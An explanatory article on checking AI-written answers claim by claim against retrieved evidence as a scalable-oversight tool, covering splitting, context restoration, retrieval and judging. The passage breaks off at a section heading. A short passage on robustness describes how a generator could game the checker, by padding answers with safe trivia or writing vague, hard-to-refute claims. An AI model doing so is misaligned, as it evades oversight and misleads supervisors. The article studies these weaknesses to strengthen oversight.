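# Checking AI answers claim by claim against retrieved evidence, as a form of oversight

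## What claim-by-claim checking is, and what oversight asks of it

Claim-by-claim checking is a way of finding factual errors in text written by an AI model. A program splits the text into short factual statements, looks for evidence on each one, and labels it supported, refuted or undecided. Researchers first used the method on model-written text to measure how often language models make factual errors. It could also be used to supervise models whose output people can no longer check by hand.

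A long answer is hard to grade as a whole because it is rarely all right or all wrong. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people and paid annotators to check each claim against Wikipedia. A typical ChatGPT biography contained about 35 separate claims in about 155 words, and 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed claims that Wikipedia supported with claims that it did not. A single true-or-false grade would give a biography with one wrong date the same mark as one that invented a whole career.

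Checking every fact by hand keeps the detail, but it is slow and expensive. The annotators cost about $4 per biography, so hand-checking the 6,500 further biographies that Min and colleagues scored automatically would have cost $26,000. A popular chatbot produces that many answers in very little time.

In 2023, Wikipedia supported only 58 percent of the facts ChatGPT stated about people, and the share fell from 80 to 16 percent as the people became more obscure. Models have improved a good deal since then. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5 percent of claims by gpt-5-thinking, a 2025 model, were incorrect. The two figures come from different tasks and standards, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Rarer errors are not necessarily easier to catch, because someone who has just read twenty correct statements has little reason to check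 the next one.

### One pass through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about Marie Curie and gets this answer:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband Pierre and Henri Becquerel, and eight years later she shared the Chemistry prize with André Debierne.

Only the last statement is false. Curie won the 1911 Chemistry prize alone. The mistake is easy to believe because Debierne was a real chemist and a close friend of the Curies.

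The model that wrote the answer is the *generator*. The *checker* is the whole pipeline that examines the answer, however many models it contains. The checker starts with *decomposition*, splitting the text into *atomic claims*, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information and can be true or false by themselves. Readers can't tell what "She" and "eight years later" refer to without the rest of the paragraph, so the checker also rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, a step called *decontextualization*. One reasonable split of the answer gives six claims.

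| Atomic claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | Supported |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867. | Supported |
| Pierre Curie was Marie Curie's husband. | Supported |
| Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie. | Supported |
| Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Henri Becquerel. | Supported |
| Marie Curie shared the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with André Debierne. | Refuted |

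To reach these verdicts, the checker needs *evidence*, meaning documents it retrieves from a fixed collection or the web. The Nobel Prize website has a page of facts for each of Curie's prizes. The 1911 page, *Marie Curie*, gives her date and place of birth, her marriage to Pierre and the prize they shared in 1903, which is enough to check the first four claims.

The claim that Becquerel was a winner is harder to check. The 1903 page, also titled *Marie Curie*, lists her share of the prize as one quarter, and its prize motivation names Becquerel as the discoverer of the radiation that the Curies studied. That motivation is consistent with his having won, but doesn't establish it. The last step of the pipeline, the *judge*, compares each claim with the evidence. A strict judge that had only this motivation would return *not enough evidence*, a verdict called an *abstention*. The checker would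 then have to search again, and any list of the 1903 laureates would be enough to check the claim.

The 1911 page refutes the claim about Debierne by giving Curie's prize share as 1/1. The judge has to infer from this that she shared the prize with nobody, so the evidence doesn't need to mention Debierne.

Five of the six claims are supported, so the answer's *factual precision*, the share of its extracted claims that the checker judges supported, is 83 percent. The score matters less to a human supervisor than seeing the one suspect claim next to the evidence against it, which they can check in seconds.

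Some checkers have separate components and three labels, but *EAVer* (2026) uses a single model to split the answer into claims, search for evidence and label each claim "supported" or "unsupported". The "unsupported" label covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that it neither confirms nor contradicts.

### Where the method came from

Claim-by-claim checking comes partly from journalism. Professional fact-checkers cannot keep up with the amount of false material online, which led to efforts to automate their work. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024) describes these efforts, which cover finding claims worth checking, retrieving evidence, reaching a verdict and explaining it. The builders of these systems generally meant them to support human decisions, not to judge truth autonomously, which matters when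 someone proposes using the same methods for supervision.

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) gave this research a large test collection. Annotators wrote single-fact claims from Wikipedia sentences, then altered the claims, for instance by negating them or swapping one person for another. In a separate round, annotators who had not seen the original sentences labelled the 185,445 claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. They were strict about refutation. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships.

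Thorne and colleagues built a baseline system that found documents, picked out sentences, and decided whether those sentences supported the claim. It gave the right label for 50.9 percent of claims, where guessing would give about 33. When it also had to produce the right evidence, it succeeded on 31.9 percent. So it labeled nearly a fifth of the claims correctly without the right evidence, at least by the annotators' records, which missed some valid evidence. Such a label is of little use to a supervisor, who would be trusting a conclusion without a sound reason for it.

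FEVER's claims were already short and came one at a time. The argument for breaking a larger judgement into pieces comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. *Factored Cognition*, a project of the research lab Ought, explored whether people could solve hard problems by combining small contributions from workers who never see the whole. Ought's thought experiment starts with a person who has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. That person can then delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each with 15 minutes of their own. Finally, every copy gets 100 assistants too, and the question is how much all these short efforts could accomplish together.

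The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had proposed iterated amplification, which trains AI systems on this pattern. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes iterated amplification and a related proposal, recursive reward modelling, as ways to split hard evaluation problems into simpler ones that people can supervise and recombine.

*What is Ought's research agenda?* reports that by June 2023 Ought was pursuing its aims through Elicit, an AI research assistant. That year *Factored Verification*, by two Elicit researchers (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023), applied the idea to model-written summaries. In their method, a language model splits a summary into claims and estimates the probability that the source text supports each one. Multiplying these probabilities gives an estimate of the probability that the source supports the whole summary, on the simplifying assumption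 that errors in different claims are independent. The method has no retrieval step because the checker is given the source text.

George and Stuhlmüller also tested whether the splitting itself helps, using a benchmark of summaries, some with a subtle error planted in them. ChatGPT classified 71.2 percent correctly when it checked each claim in a separate prompt, but only 63.3 percent when it listed and checked all the claims at once, which is direct evidence for splitting. GPT-4, a stronger model, classified 76.2 percent correctly with separate checks, but did almost as well, at 75.5 percent, when it reasoned step by step about the summary. Splitting may help less as models get better at keeping track of a whole text, though results from two 2023 models aren't enough to establish this.

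*ElementCheck* (2026) credits Min and colleagues as the first to propose fact-checking long texts by their atomic claims. The automated version of their method, FActScore, uses a language model to split a biography into claims, retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and has a model judge each claim against them. In 2024 a team at Google DeepMind introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which replaced the fixed copy of Wikipedia with Google searches so that the method could cover many more subjects.

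### What oversight asks

The term *scalable oversight* goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, its training would reward whatever a user would approve of after hours of careful inspection, but nobody has hours to spend on every training example. The trainers instead rely on signals that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. That signal can differ from the real goal, because a robot that hides the mess under the rug also leaves no visible dirt.

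Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, emphasize ability instead. They describe the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, including systems that deliberately mislead their supervisors. A survey of the field, *AI Alignment* (2023), gives both reasons. Together they suggest a working definition: scalable oversight is supervision that stays reliable as models' outputs become too numerous or too difficult for people to check unaided.

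Claim checking helps with the volume of material to check. It helps with difficult material only if the individual claims are easier to judge than the whole answer, as they are for Marie Curie. A claim from a specialised field can be just as hard to judge on its own. When George and Stuhlmüller gave academic claims to non-expert contractors, the contractors' agreement on which ones were unsupported was only 38 percent.

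*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, so human operators may struggle to verify that oversight. Yet there is no documented case of a leading lab using scalable oversight protocols in production, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

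Sandwiching, proposed by Ajeya Cotra, is a way to test whether supervision works on outputs that people can't check. Researchers choose a task at which the model beats ordinary people but experts beat the model. The ordinary people supervise the model as best they can, and the researchers score the result against expert judgement or known answers only afterwards. Bowman and colleagues ran a small trial of this kind on two sets of exam and reading questions. People who could consult an unreliable chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it. Researchers can test claim checkers in the same way, using claims whose truth is hidden from the checker but known to the experimenters.

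There are four tests that a claim checker has to pass before its verdicts can serve as oversight.

The first requirement is accuracy on individual claims, which a good average does not guarantee. FActScore's automated version came within 2 percent of the human figure for a model's overall score, but wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims can cancel out in such a total. Wrongly rejecting a claim wastes a reviewer's time, while wrongly accepting one lets an error through. George and Stuhlmüller reviewed about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts and agreed with every "supported", but with only 66 percent of the "unsupported" ones. *Factuality of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a checker built on GPT-4 and Google search that did let false claims through, with an F1 score of only 0.63 at identifying them. F1 combines the share of false claims caught with the share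 of alarms that were justified, and a perfect checker scores 1.

A checker also needs to be independent, meaning that its verdicts stay informative when the generator is wrong. If 95 of 100 claims are true, a checker that accepts everything is right 95 times but catches none of the five errors. Suppose the generator named Debierne because he appears so often alongside the Curies in its training data. A judge trained on much the same data may rate the claim as plausible for the same reason. Retrieved evidence guards against this, but checkers don't always retrieve any. EAVer rates its own confidence in each claim and skips the search when it is highly confident of every claim about a given person or thing. This saves searches but leaves those verdicts dependent on the model's memory.

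Oversight also requires the checker to be robust under pressure. A checker that works on ordinary answers may stop working once developers train the generator to pass it, or once a generator tries to deceive it. This pressure could improve answers, for instance by leading the generator to drop the claim about Debierne. It could also lead the generator to pad the answer with safe trivia, or to write that Curie "was later honoured again alongside distinguished colleagues", which is misleading and very hard to refute.

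The last test is coverage. The checker has to be able to detect the errors that matter. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because they consist of specific, undisputed facts. Their score gives every fact equal weight and ignores omissions. Deleting the final clause of the Curie answer raises its factual precision to 100 percent, but the reader no longer learns that she won a second Nobel Prize. Other outputs barely resemble a list of facts. *AI Alignment* lists complex code and summaries of whole books among the things that are hard for people to evaluate, and a program can be dangerous even if it contains no factual claims to check against an encyclopedia.

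## Splitting an answer into checkable claims

The judge checks only the claims that the splitter produces. If the splitter drops a false statement or rewrites it into a true one, the error will go undetected even with better evidence and a better judge.

A splitter has to find the sentences that contain something to check, work out what their pronouns and other references mean, and decide how small to make the claims and how much of the surrounding text to add to each one. Four well-known methods prompt a language model to do this, but make the choices differently. The first two were FActScore and SAFE. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) is a variant of FActScore that extracts only verifiable claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduced Claimify and compared it with SAFE, VeriScore and other methods.

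| Choice | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore | Claimify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with nothing to check | No filter | No filter | Skips them | Skips them, and trims mixed sentences |
| Pronouns and ambiguity | Leaves pronouns in place | Rewrites each claim in a separate step | Resolves them while extracting | Resolves them before splitting, or discards the sentence |
| Claim size | As small as possible | FActScore's prompt with added instructions | Fewer claims, each verifiable | Simple claims, with no target size |
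| Restored context | None, but the judge is told the topic | Enough for the claim to stand alone | Enough for the claim to stand alone | The same, with inferred details in brackets |

### Finding the sentences worth checking

Chatbot answers contain advice, opinions and pleasantries as well as facts. Metropolitansky and Larson took 396 Microsoft Copilot answers from BingCheck, an existing public dataset. Three annotators, including one of the researchers, marked which of the 6,490 sentences contained a factual claim, and about 63 percent did. The researchers then ran each claim-extraction method with the same model, GPT-4o. They also broke sentences into individual details and counted how many of the checkable details appeared in the extracted claims.

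| Method | Factual sentences that yielded a claim | Other sentences correctly skipped | Checkable details covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 99.5% | 6.5% | 87.4% |
| VeriScore | 67.8% | 97.9% | 56.1% |
| Claimify | 93.9% | 88.3% | 87.6% |

SAFE extracted claims from almost every sentence, including more than nine in ten of those with no facts. That wastes searches on opinions that no evidence could settle. VeriScore, by contrast, skipped about a third of the factual sentences. Skipping facts is worse for oversight, because a reviewer can dismiss a pointless claim but won't notice a missing one. Even Claimify left out about one in eight checkable details.

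Many sentences mix checkable and uncheckable content. In "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", evidence can verify the number of stars and stripes but not whether the flag is iconic. Claimify rewrites such a sentence to keep only the checkable part before splitting it into claims. When Metropolitansky and Larson removed this selection stage, Claimify's coverage score, which rewards including checkable details and leaving out the rest, fell from 83.7 to 54.4 percent. The comparison comes from Claimify's own developers and uses a single dataset. A language model labelled the details, though the developers agreed with 97 percent of its coverage labels in a sample of 80 sentences.

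### Resolving pronouns and ambiguity

FActScore doesn't replace pronouns, so a claim may read "He was a director." This mostly works for biographies because the judge's instructions name the person. It works less well when an answer discusses several people, as the Curie answer does. SAFE and VeriScore therefore replace pronouns with names. When VeriScore's splitter processes a sentence, it also reads the three sentences before it and the one after it.

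References to time are easier to miss. The Curie answer ends "and eight years later she shared the Chemistry prize with André Debierne." Replacing only the pronoun gives "Eight years later, Marie Curie shared the Chemistry prize with André Debierne", which reads like a complete claim but has no date. A search for it might return pages about the 1935 Chemistry prize, which Curie's daughter Irène shared with her husband. With evidence about the wrong prize, the judge might abstain when it should refute the claim.

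The judge can also miss wrong dates. If the answer had said "nine years later", a judge that ignored the phrase would still find that Curie won a Chemistry prize and accept the claim. To prevent this, the splitter has to replace the phrase with a year. For "eight years later", it has to find 1903 earlier in the sentence, add eight, and write 1911 into the claim.

Sometimes a phrase is ambiguous even in context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence crediting AI with advances in renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at two companies. It could mean that each company saw both advances or that each saw one. Claimify uses its model to assess whether readers would probably agree on one reading given the context. If not, it discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. Depending on the model, it discarded between 2.4 and 5.4 percent of sentences.

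Discarding vague sentences avoids checking claims the answer never made, but a supervisor would do better to see those sentences, since vague text can still mislead. Claimify can also fail to detect missing information. For example, "The unemployment rate decreased in California" contains no ambiguous phrase, but nobody can check it without knowing the period.

### Choosing the size of a claim

There is no natural point at which to stop splitting an answer into claims. The claim that California and New York banned plastic bags can be split into one claim for each state, but Metropolitansky and Larson note that a splitter could continue until it reached "California exists." Factual precision is the share of extracted claims that the evidence supports, so it can change with how the answer is split, and three ways of splitting the Curie answer give three different scores.

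| Split | Claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Three coarse claims | Born in Warsaw in 1867; shared the 1903 prize with her husband Pierre and Becquerel; **shared the 1911 prize with Debierne** | 2/3 (67%) |
| Six claims, as in the first example | Warsaw; 1867; Pierre was her husband; shared the 1903 prize with Pierre; shared it with Becquerel; **shared the 1911 prize with Debierne** | 5/6 (83%) |
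| Seven fine claims | Warsaw; 1867; Pierre was her husband; shared the 1903 prize with Pierre; shared it with Becquerel; won the 1911 prize; **shared that prize with Debierne** | 6/7 (86%) |

The answer contains the same single error (in bold) each time. The seven-claim split scores highest because it divides the false statement into a true part and a false part. Adding ten claims like "1867 is a year" would raise the score to 16/17, or 94 percent. Real splitters produce such claims. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, give "12 Feb. 2025 is a date" as an example of what FActScore extracts. They found that FActScore's prompt produced an average of 22.9 claims per text, compared with 8.3 for VeriScore's.

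The same dilution occurs with real rumours. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) splits 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims. About 20 percent of the rumours were false, but only 8 percent of the smaller claims were. Precision scores are therefore comparable only if the same splitter produced the claims. The number of refuted claims is steadier, at one in every row of the table.

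The best claim size also depends on the judge. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) merged single-fact claims into larger claims of two, four, eight or sixteen facts. They measured each judge's confidence as the gap between the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false". With retrieved evidence, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters was most confident about single facts, while a smaller model trained for fact-checking was most confident about claims containing four.

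Lu and colleagues used this finding to train a small controller that decides whether to split each claim in two. They rewarded the controller when splitting raised the judge's confidence, which can be measured without correct labels. For claims from the search assistant Perplexity, accuracy rose by an average of 12 percentage points. For ChatGPT's claims, confidence rose without a matching gain in accuracy, and the controller was rewarded for splits that made the judge less accurate. On ChatGPT claims containing four facts, a judge with retrieved evidence was right 65 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent when using FActScore's splitting.

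### Restoring context without changing the claim

Splitting removes context and decontextualization adds it back, so the two steps can undo each other. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the example of a biography that wrongly calls Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. Splitting the sentence gives three claims: he was a director, he was highly influential, and he worked in 1930s cinema. Only the last is false. Decontextualization turns the first into "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director" and adds the 1930s to the second as well, so all three claims are then false.

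Adding context to each sentence before splitting it causes a different problem. The splitter then extracts the same background fact, such as "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker", from several sentences, and the fact counts each time.

The added context can also be wrong. In one case the rewriting step gave the wrestler Fuerza Guerrera the real name of another wrestler. The judge then rejected the true claim that he had begun his wrestling career.

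Wanner and colleagues' proposed solution, DnDScore, keeps both versions of each claim. The judge checks the short version and uses the long version as background. For the Curie answer, it would check "she shared the prize with Debierne" and use the long version to identify the person and the prize.

Wanner and colleagues tested several ways of combining claim splitting with added context on the same biographies, written by 12 language models. FActScore's judge rated 33.0 percent of the claims as supported when they had no added context, and 46.0 percent when context was added after splitting. The figure was 61.5 percent, nearly double the first, when context was added before splitting and the judge was given both versions of each claim.

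These percentages are scores rather than accuracies, so they don't establish which combination is best, but the lowest is probably too low. In a closer comparison of claims with and without context, most verdicts that changed went from false to true, and nearly half of those changes involved replacing a pronoun with a name.

Metropolitansky and Larson judge whether a claim includes enough context by testing whether the missing context changes the verdict. They write the fullest possible version of the claim, retrieve evidence for both versions, and compare the verdicts. Suppose a sentence about John Smith's remarks on electric vehicles on a podcast is reduced to "John Smith supports government regulations." Evidence that he opposes regulating something else could wrongly refute this claim, even though it seems clear by itself.

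With Google searches, 11.5 percent of Claimify's claims received a different verdict when their missing context was added. For another 7.9 percent, both the short claim and the full version passed, but the evidence for the short claim did not support the full version, so the short claim had passed on the wrong evidence. Other methods did slightly worse. Some of these mismatches may come from variation in the search results rather than the claims.

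### Whether splitting improves the verdict

In an early test, George and Stuhlmüller found that splitting helped ChatGPT more than GPT-4. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) found a similar pattern in a larger experiment. They compared three ways of splitting with no splitting, on four datasets and with up to three judges. In each case the checker retrieved evidence and combined the results into one verdict on the whole text. The table shows some of the results as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50 percent.

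| Text | Judge | No splitting | VeriScore's splitting | FActScore's splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Short claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

On the Wikipedia claims, FActScore's splitting slightly improved the results of AlignScore, the weaker judge, but lowered MiniCheck's score by nearly nine points. Splitting helped more on longer texts, though FActScore's very fine-grained claims still led to poor results with GPT-4o-mini.

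Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Small claims are easier to judge, but each one adds another chance of a splitting or retrieval error. Let *A*(whole) and *A*(small) be the judge's accuracy on the whole text and on the smaller claims, before counting those errors. Let *e* be the chance of a retrieval error without splitting, and *E* the combined chance of retrieval and splitting errors with it. Splitting helps when

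*A*(small) × (1 − *E*) > *A*(whole) × (1 − *e*).

Suppose *e* is 5 percent and *E* is 15 percent. If splitting raises a weak judge's accuracy on each claim from 60 to 80 percent, its overall accuracy rises from 57 to 68 percent. If splitting raises a strong judge's accuracy only from 85 to 90 percent, its overall accuracy falls from about 81 to 76.5 percent. The same splitter can therefore help one judge and harm another. These numbers are invented, as Hu and colleagues did not measure *e* or *E*.

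The rule for combining verdicts matters too. Suppose an answer passes only if all its claims pass, and the judge wrongly rejects 5 percent of true claims. If those errors are independent, a fully correct answer fails 14 percent of the time with three claims and 30 percent with seven.

#### Evidence for each claim

Akhter and colleagues tested whether each small claim in a rumour needs its own evidence. Annotators picked out the passages relevant to each claim, and Qwen3-14B, an open model, judged the whole rumour. Its F1 score, averaged over true and false rumours, was 0.56 without splitting and 0.63 when each claim came with its own passages. Repeating all the evidence after every claim gave 0.59, which was not a clear improvement.

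However, both split versions also gave the model the annotators' verdict on each part, which a checker in real use would not have. With separate passages but no verdicts, the score was 0.55, no better than without splitting. When Qwen predicted the verdicts, the score was 0.60. On MMM-Fact, a larger fact-checking dataset, the model had neither separate passages nor verdicts, and splitting lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688. A checker that splits answers should therefore search separately for each claim, but better evidence alone may not raise its score.

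#### Training the splitter

Magomere and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to split text into claims. They first trained it to imitate a model about fifty times larger, then rewarded it for correct formatting, for splits that led the judge to the right verdict, and for meeting a quality checklist. Its average F1 over six tests was 71.8 percent, compared with 69.8 for VeriScore's prompt and 65.5 for FActScore's. The larger model reached 71.1 with a prompt alone, so training made up for the difference in size.

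The checklist was important. When Magomere and colleagues started from the untrained model and rewarded only formatting and the judge's verdicts, the splitter learned to produce fewer, coarser claims. Its F1 rose from 67.5 to 72.7 percent on Perplexity's biographies, which resembled its training data, but fell from 68.6 to 64.9 percent on ChatGPT answers to general knowledge questions.

A checker can miss errors when the claims it checks are too coarse. On long Copilot answers, Lu and colleagues' controller produced fewer than two claims per answer, and the checker passed 94 percent of the good answers but caught only 8 percent of the bad ones. With the new splitter, the checker caught 50 percent of the bad answers, but its F1 fell from 68 percent to 59, so a developer choosing by F1 would have picked the version that missed almost every bad answer.

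#### Splitting compared with an equally detailed prompt

A fair comparison of claim-by-claim and whole-answer judging should use equally careful prompts for both. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) made such a comparison with four judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labelled the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. One prompt told the judge to split the candidate into claims, and the other told it to assess the candidate as a whole for correctness, completeness and unsupported detail.

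On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are mostly common misconceptions, splitting answers into claims raised accuracy by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points, though the difference was statistically significant for only two judges. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose full answers have several parts, splitting lowered accuracy by 7 to 16 points.

The ASQA result is mainly about omissions. Half the candidates contained only part of the reference answer, and Zhang counted them as partially supported even if everything in them was true. A judge that checks a true but incomplete candidate claim by claim finds nothing wrong. GPT-4.1 recognised 16 percent of the incomplete answers when it split the candidate into claims, about 47 percent when it assessed the candidate as a whole, and 87 percent when it instead split the reference and looked for each piece in the candidate.

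Zhang also labelled 60 answers by a looser standard that accepted correct but incomplete answers. By that standard, all three judges tested did better when the candidate was split, but only by one or two answers. Zhang ran all the checks in a single prompt, but George and Stuhlmüller found that ChatGPT did better with a separate prompt for each claim. So the experiment leaves open whether separate checks would help newer models find false claims.

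The shortened Curie answer reaches 100 percent precision by leaving out the second Nobel Prize. A checker that also split a reference biography into claims would find the prize missing from the answer. This requires a reference that states what a complete answer should contain, and supervisors often don't have one.

#### What splitting offers a supervisor

Claims that distort the answer probably don't explain all these mixed results. In Metropolitansky and Larson's automated check, the source text supported 99.0 percent of Claimify's claims and 96.6 percent of SAFE's. But a faithful claim that makes sense by itself can still lead to the wrong verdict, as the John Smith example shows. Auditing the extracted claims also doesn't reveal any that the splitter missed.

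Most of these experiments score a single verdict on a whole text, and a strong judge often does as well or better on this without splitting the text into claims. But a single verdict doesn't show a supervisor where the error is, and checking smaller units seems to help with that. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) looked for errors by testing whether a model's repeated answers agreed, without retrieving evidence, and found that scoring individual claims generally worked better than scoring sentences. It would make sense to run both whole-answer and claim-by-claim checks, and send an answer to a person when the results differ.

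### Signs of a bad split

A splitter can drop a qualifier and change what a claim is about. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a sentence that calls someone named Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. If the splitter shortens it to "Miller has been described as an architect", a page about a different Miller who designs buildings could appear to support it.

Splitting a sentence into claims can lose the relation between them. For example, "After winning the 1903 prize, Marie Curie moved to Paris" is false because she had moved there in 1891, but it splits into two true claims, "Marie Curie won the 1903 prize" and "Marie Curie moved to Paris". Causes, comparisons and attributions can be lost in the same way, and a writer could exploit this. The splitter should keep the relation as a separate claim.

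The language model that splits an answer into claims may silently replace a false detail with the true one. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of a wrong birth date that becomes correct during splitting. The judge then marks a claim as supported even though the answer never made it.

Repeated claims add checking work and give some facts extra weight in the score. Huang measures repetition by grouping claims where one implies another, then calculating the entropy of the groups, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of claims in each group. Higher values mean less overlap or more distinct claims. In the seven-claim split of the Curie answer, "shared that prize with Debierne" implies "won the 1911 prize", so those two form one group. The entropy is 1.75 using natural logarithms, lower than the 1.79 for the six-claim split. The six-claim version scores better on this measure, even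 though the extra claim raised factual precision.

To detect claims that were never extracted, Huang combines the extracted claims and has a model estimate whether they support the whole original text. A second check, whether the original text supports each claim, catches changes of meaning, including errors silently corrected during extraction.

Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify splitting errors and found that FActScore tends to split too finely, while VeriScore tends to leave out context. They then had the splitter revise its claims using this feedback. With FActScore's splitting and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this raised balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers from 57.9 to 67.0 percent, slightly above the 65.3 percent without splitting.

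If the checker's display links each claim to the words it came from in the answer, a reviewer can also see which parts no claim covers and read them directly.

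## Retrieving evidence and judging each claim

Once the splitter has listed an answer's claims, the checker has to find documents that bear on each one and decide what they establish. Either step can produce a wrong verdict, and the fix depends on which one failed. A better judge won't help if the search missed the decisive page, and another search only adds work if the judge misread a page it already had.

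### Choosing where to look

Many chatbots link their statements to sources, and the simplest check is to open each link and see whether the page supports the claim. This exposes invented and misquoted references, but it doesn't show that the claim is true. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out that a cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, and that claims drawn from several documents often have no citation to check. The generator also chose the sources. The false claim that Curie shared her 1911 prize would pass if the answer cited a blog post with the same mistake.

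A fixed collection, such as a saved copy of Wikipedia, doesn't depend on what the generator cited. It also stays the same between runs, so developers can repeat a test and trace an error to a particular passage. But a verdict of "not enough evidence" means only that this collection doesn't settle the claim, and the collection can have large gaps. AVeriTeC is a dataset of real-world claims that fact-checkers have investigated, with an archive of web pages for each claim. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) looked at 99 claims for which the annotators had cited web pages and found that the archive held every cited page for only 39.

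The open web covers far more, but the checker can use only what its search tool returns. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on 2,100 questions about same-day BBC stories from six regional services. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 percent of its responses and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did, probably in part because the BBC restricts scraping and some companies comply. For questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any other site. One question was about the share of the world's merchant mariners who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7 percent, but a chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10 to 12 percent, and answered 10. A claim checker that made the same substitution would refute a claim that matched the BBC's report, and the supervisor would see a confident verdict with a link to a real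 source.

A web search may also turn up an existing fact-check of the exact claim being checked. In the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, chatbots tested on claims from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact cited PolitiFact more often than any other source. It is sensible for a checker to look up an expert's verdict, but success at this is weak evidence of how well it would judge a claim that nobody has investigated, which is the usual task when it supervises a model's new output.

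### Reducing millions of passages to a few

A judge can read only a limited amount of text. Pavlíček and colleagues' checker gave its judge at most eight passages of up to 2,400 characters each, chosen from as many as 20.8 million.

Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the claim. The standard formula, BM25, gives more weight to rare words and adjusts for passage length. It works well for unusual names such as "Debierne", but it could miss a page that says "Madame Skłodowska received the award alone", which shares almost no words with the claim.

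Embedding search can find such a page. A model turns the claim and every passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The checker then picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to the claim's. Embedding search is weak on details, since passages about Curie's 1903 and 1911 prizes have similar meanings and may get similar embeddings.

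Hybrid search combines the keyword and embedding rankings. In Pavlíček and colleagues' version, a passage gains 1/(60 + *r*) points for each list it appears on, where *r* is its position counted from zero. A passage at the top of one list and missing from the other scores 1/60, or 0.017. A passage in twentieth place on both lists scores 2/79, or 0.025, so the formula favours passages that both methods find. In a test on all of Wikipedia, hybrid search gave the judge complete evidence for 109 of 128 claims, compared with 86 for keyword search and 111 for embedding search, so adding keywords to embedding search did not improve retrieval in this test.

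The checker can then *rerank* the best candidates with a model that reads the claim and a passage together. Reranking is more precise than comparing two embeddings made separately, but too slow to run on millions of passages. Pavlíček and colleagues reranked only the top 40.

Ullrich, Mlynář and Drchal (2024), in *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC*, found that some source documents ran to hundreds of thousands of characters, while their embedding model could read only about 2,000. Many of these documents were laws and transcripts, in which a human fact-checker would scroll to the relevant page. The researchers therefore split documents into chunks and gave the judge the neighbouring chunks as context.

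They also had to deal with repetition, because ten websites may carry the same sentence. Their system picks chunks one at a time, each time choosing the chunk with the highest value of

0.75 × (similarity to the claim) − 0.25 × (similarity to the closest chunk already chosen).

Suppose one chunk has a similarity of 0.80 to the claim and 0.95 to a chunk already on the list, which gives it a score of 0.36. Another chunk, with similarities of 0.70 and 0.30, scores 0.45, so the system adds it first even though it is less similar to the claim. This fairly simple system came third in a 2024 competition on AVeriTeC. It gave the right label with adequate evidence for 50.4 percent of claims, compared with 11 percent for the organisers' baseline.

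### One search or several

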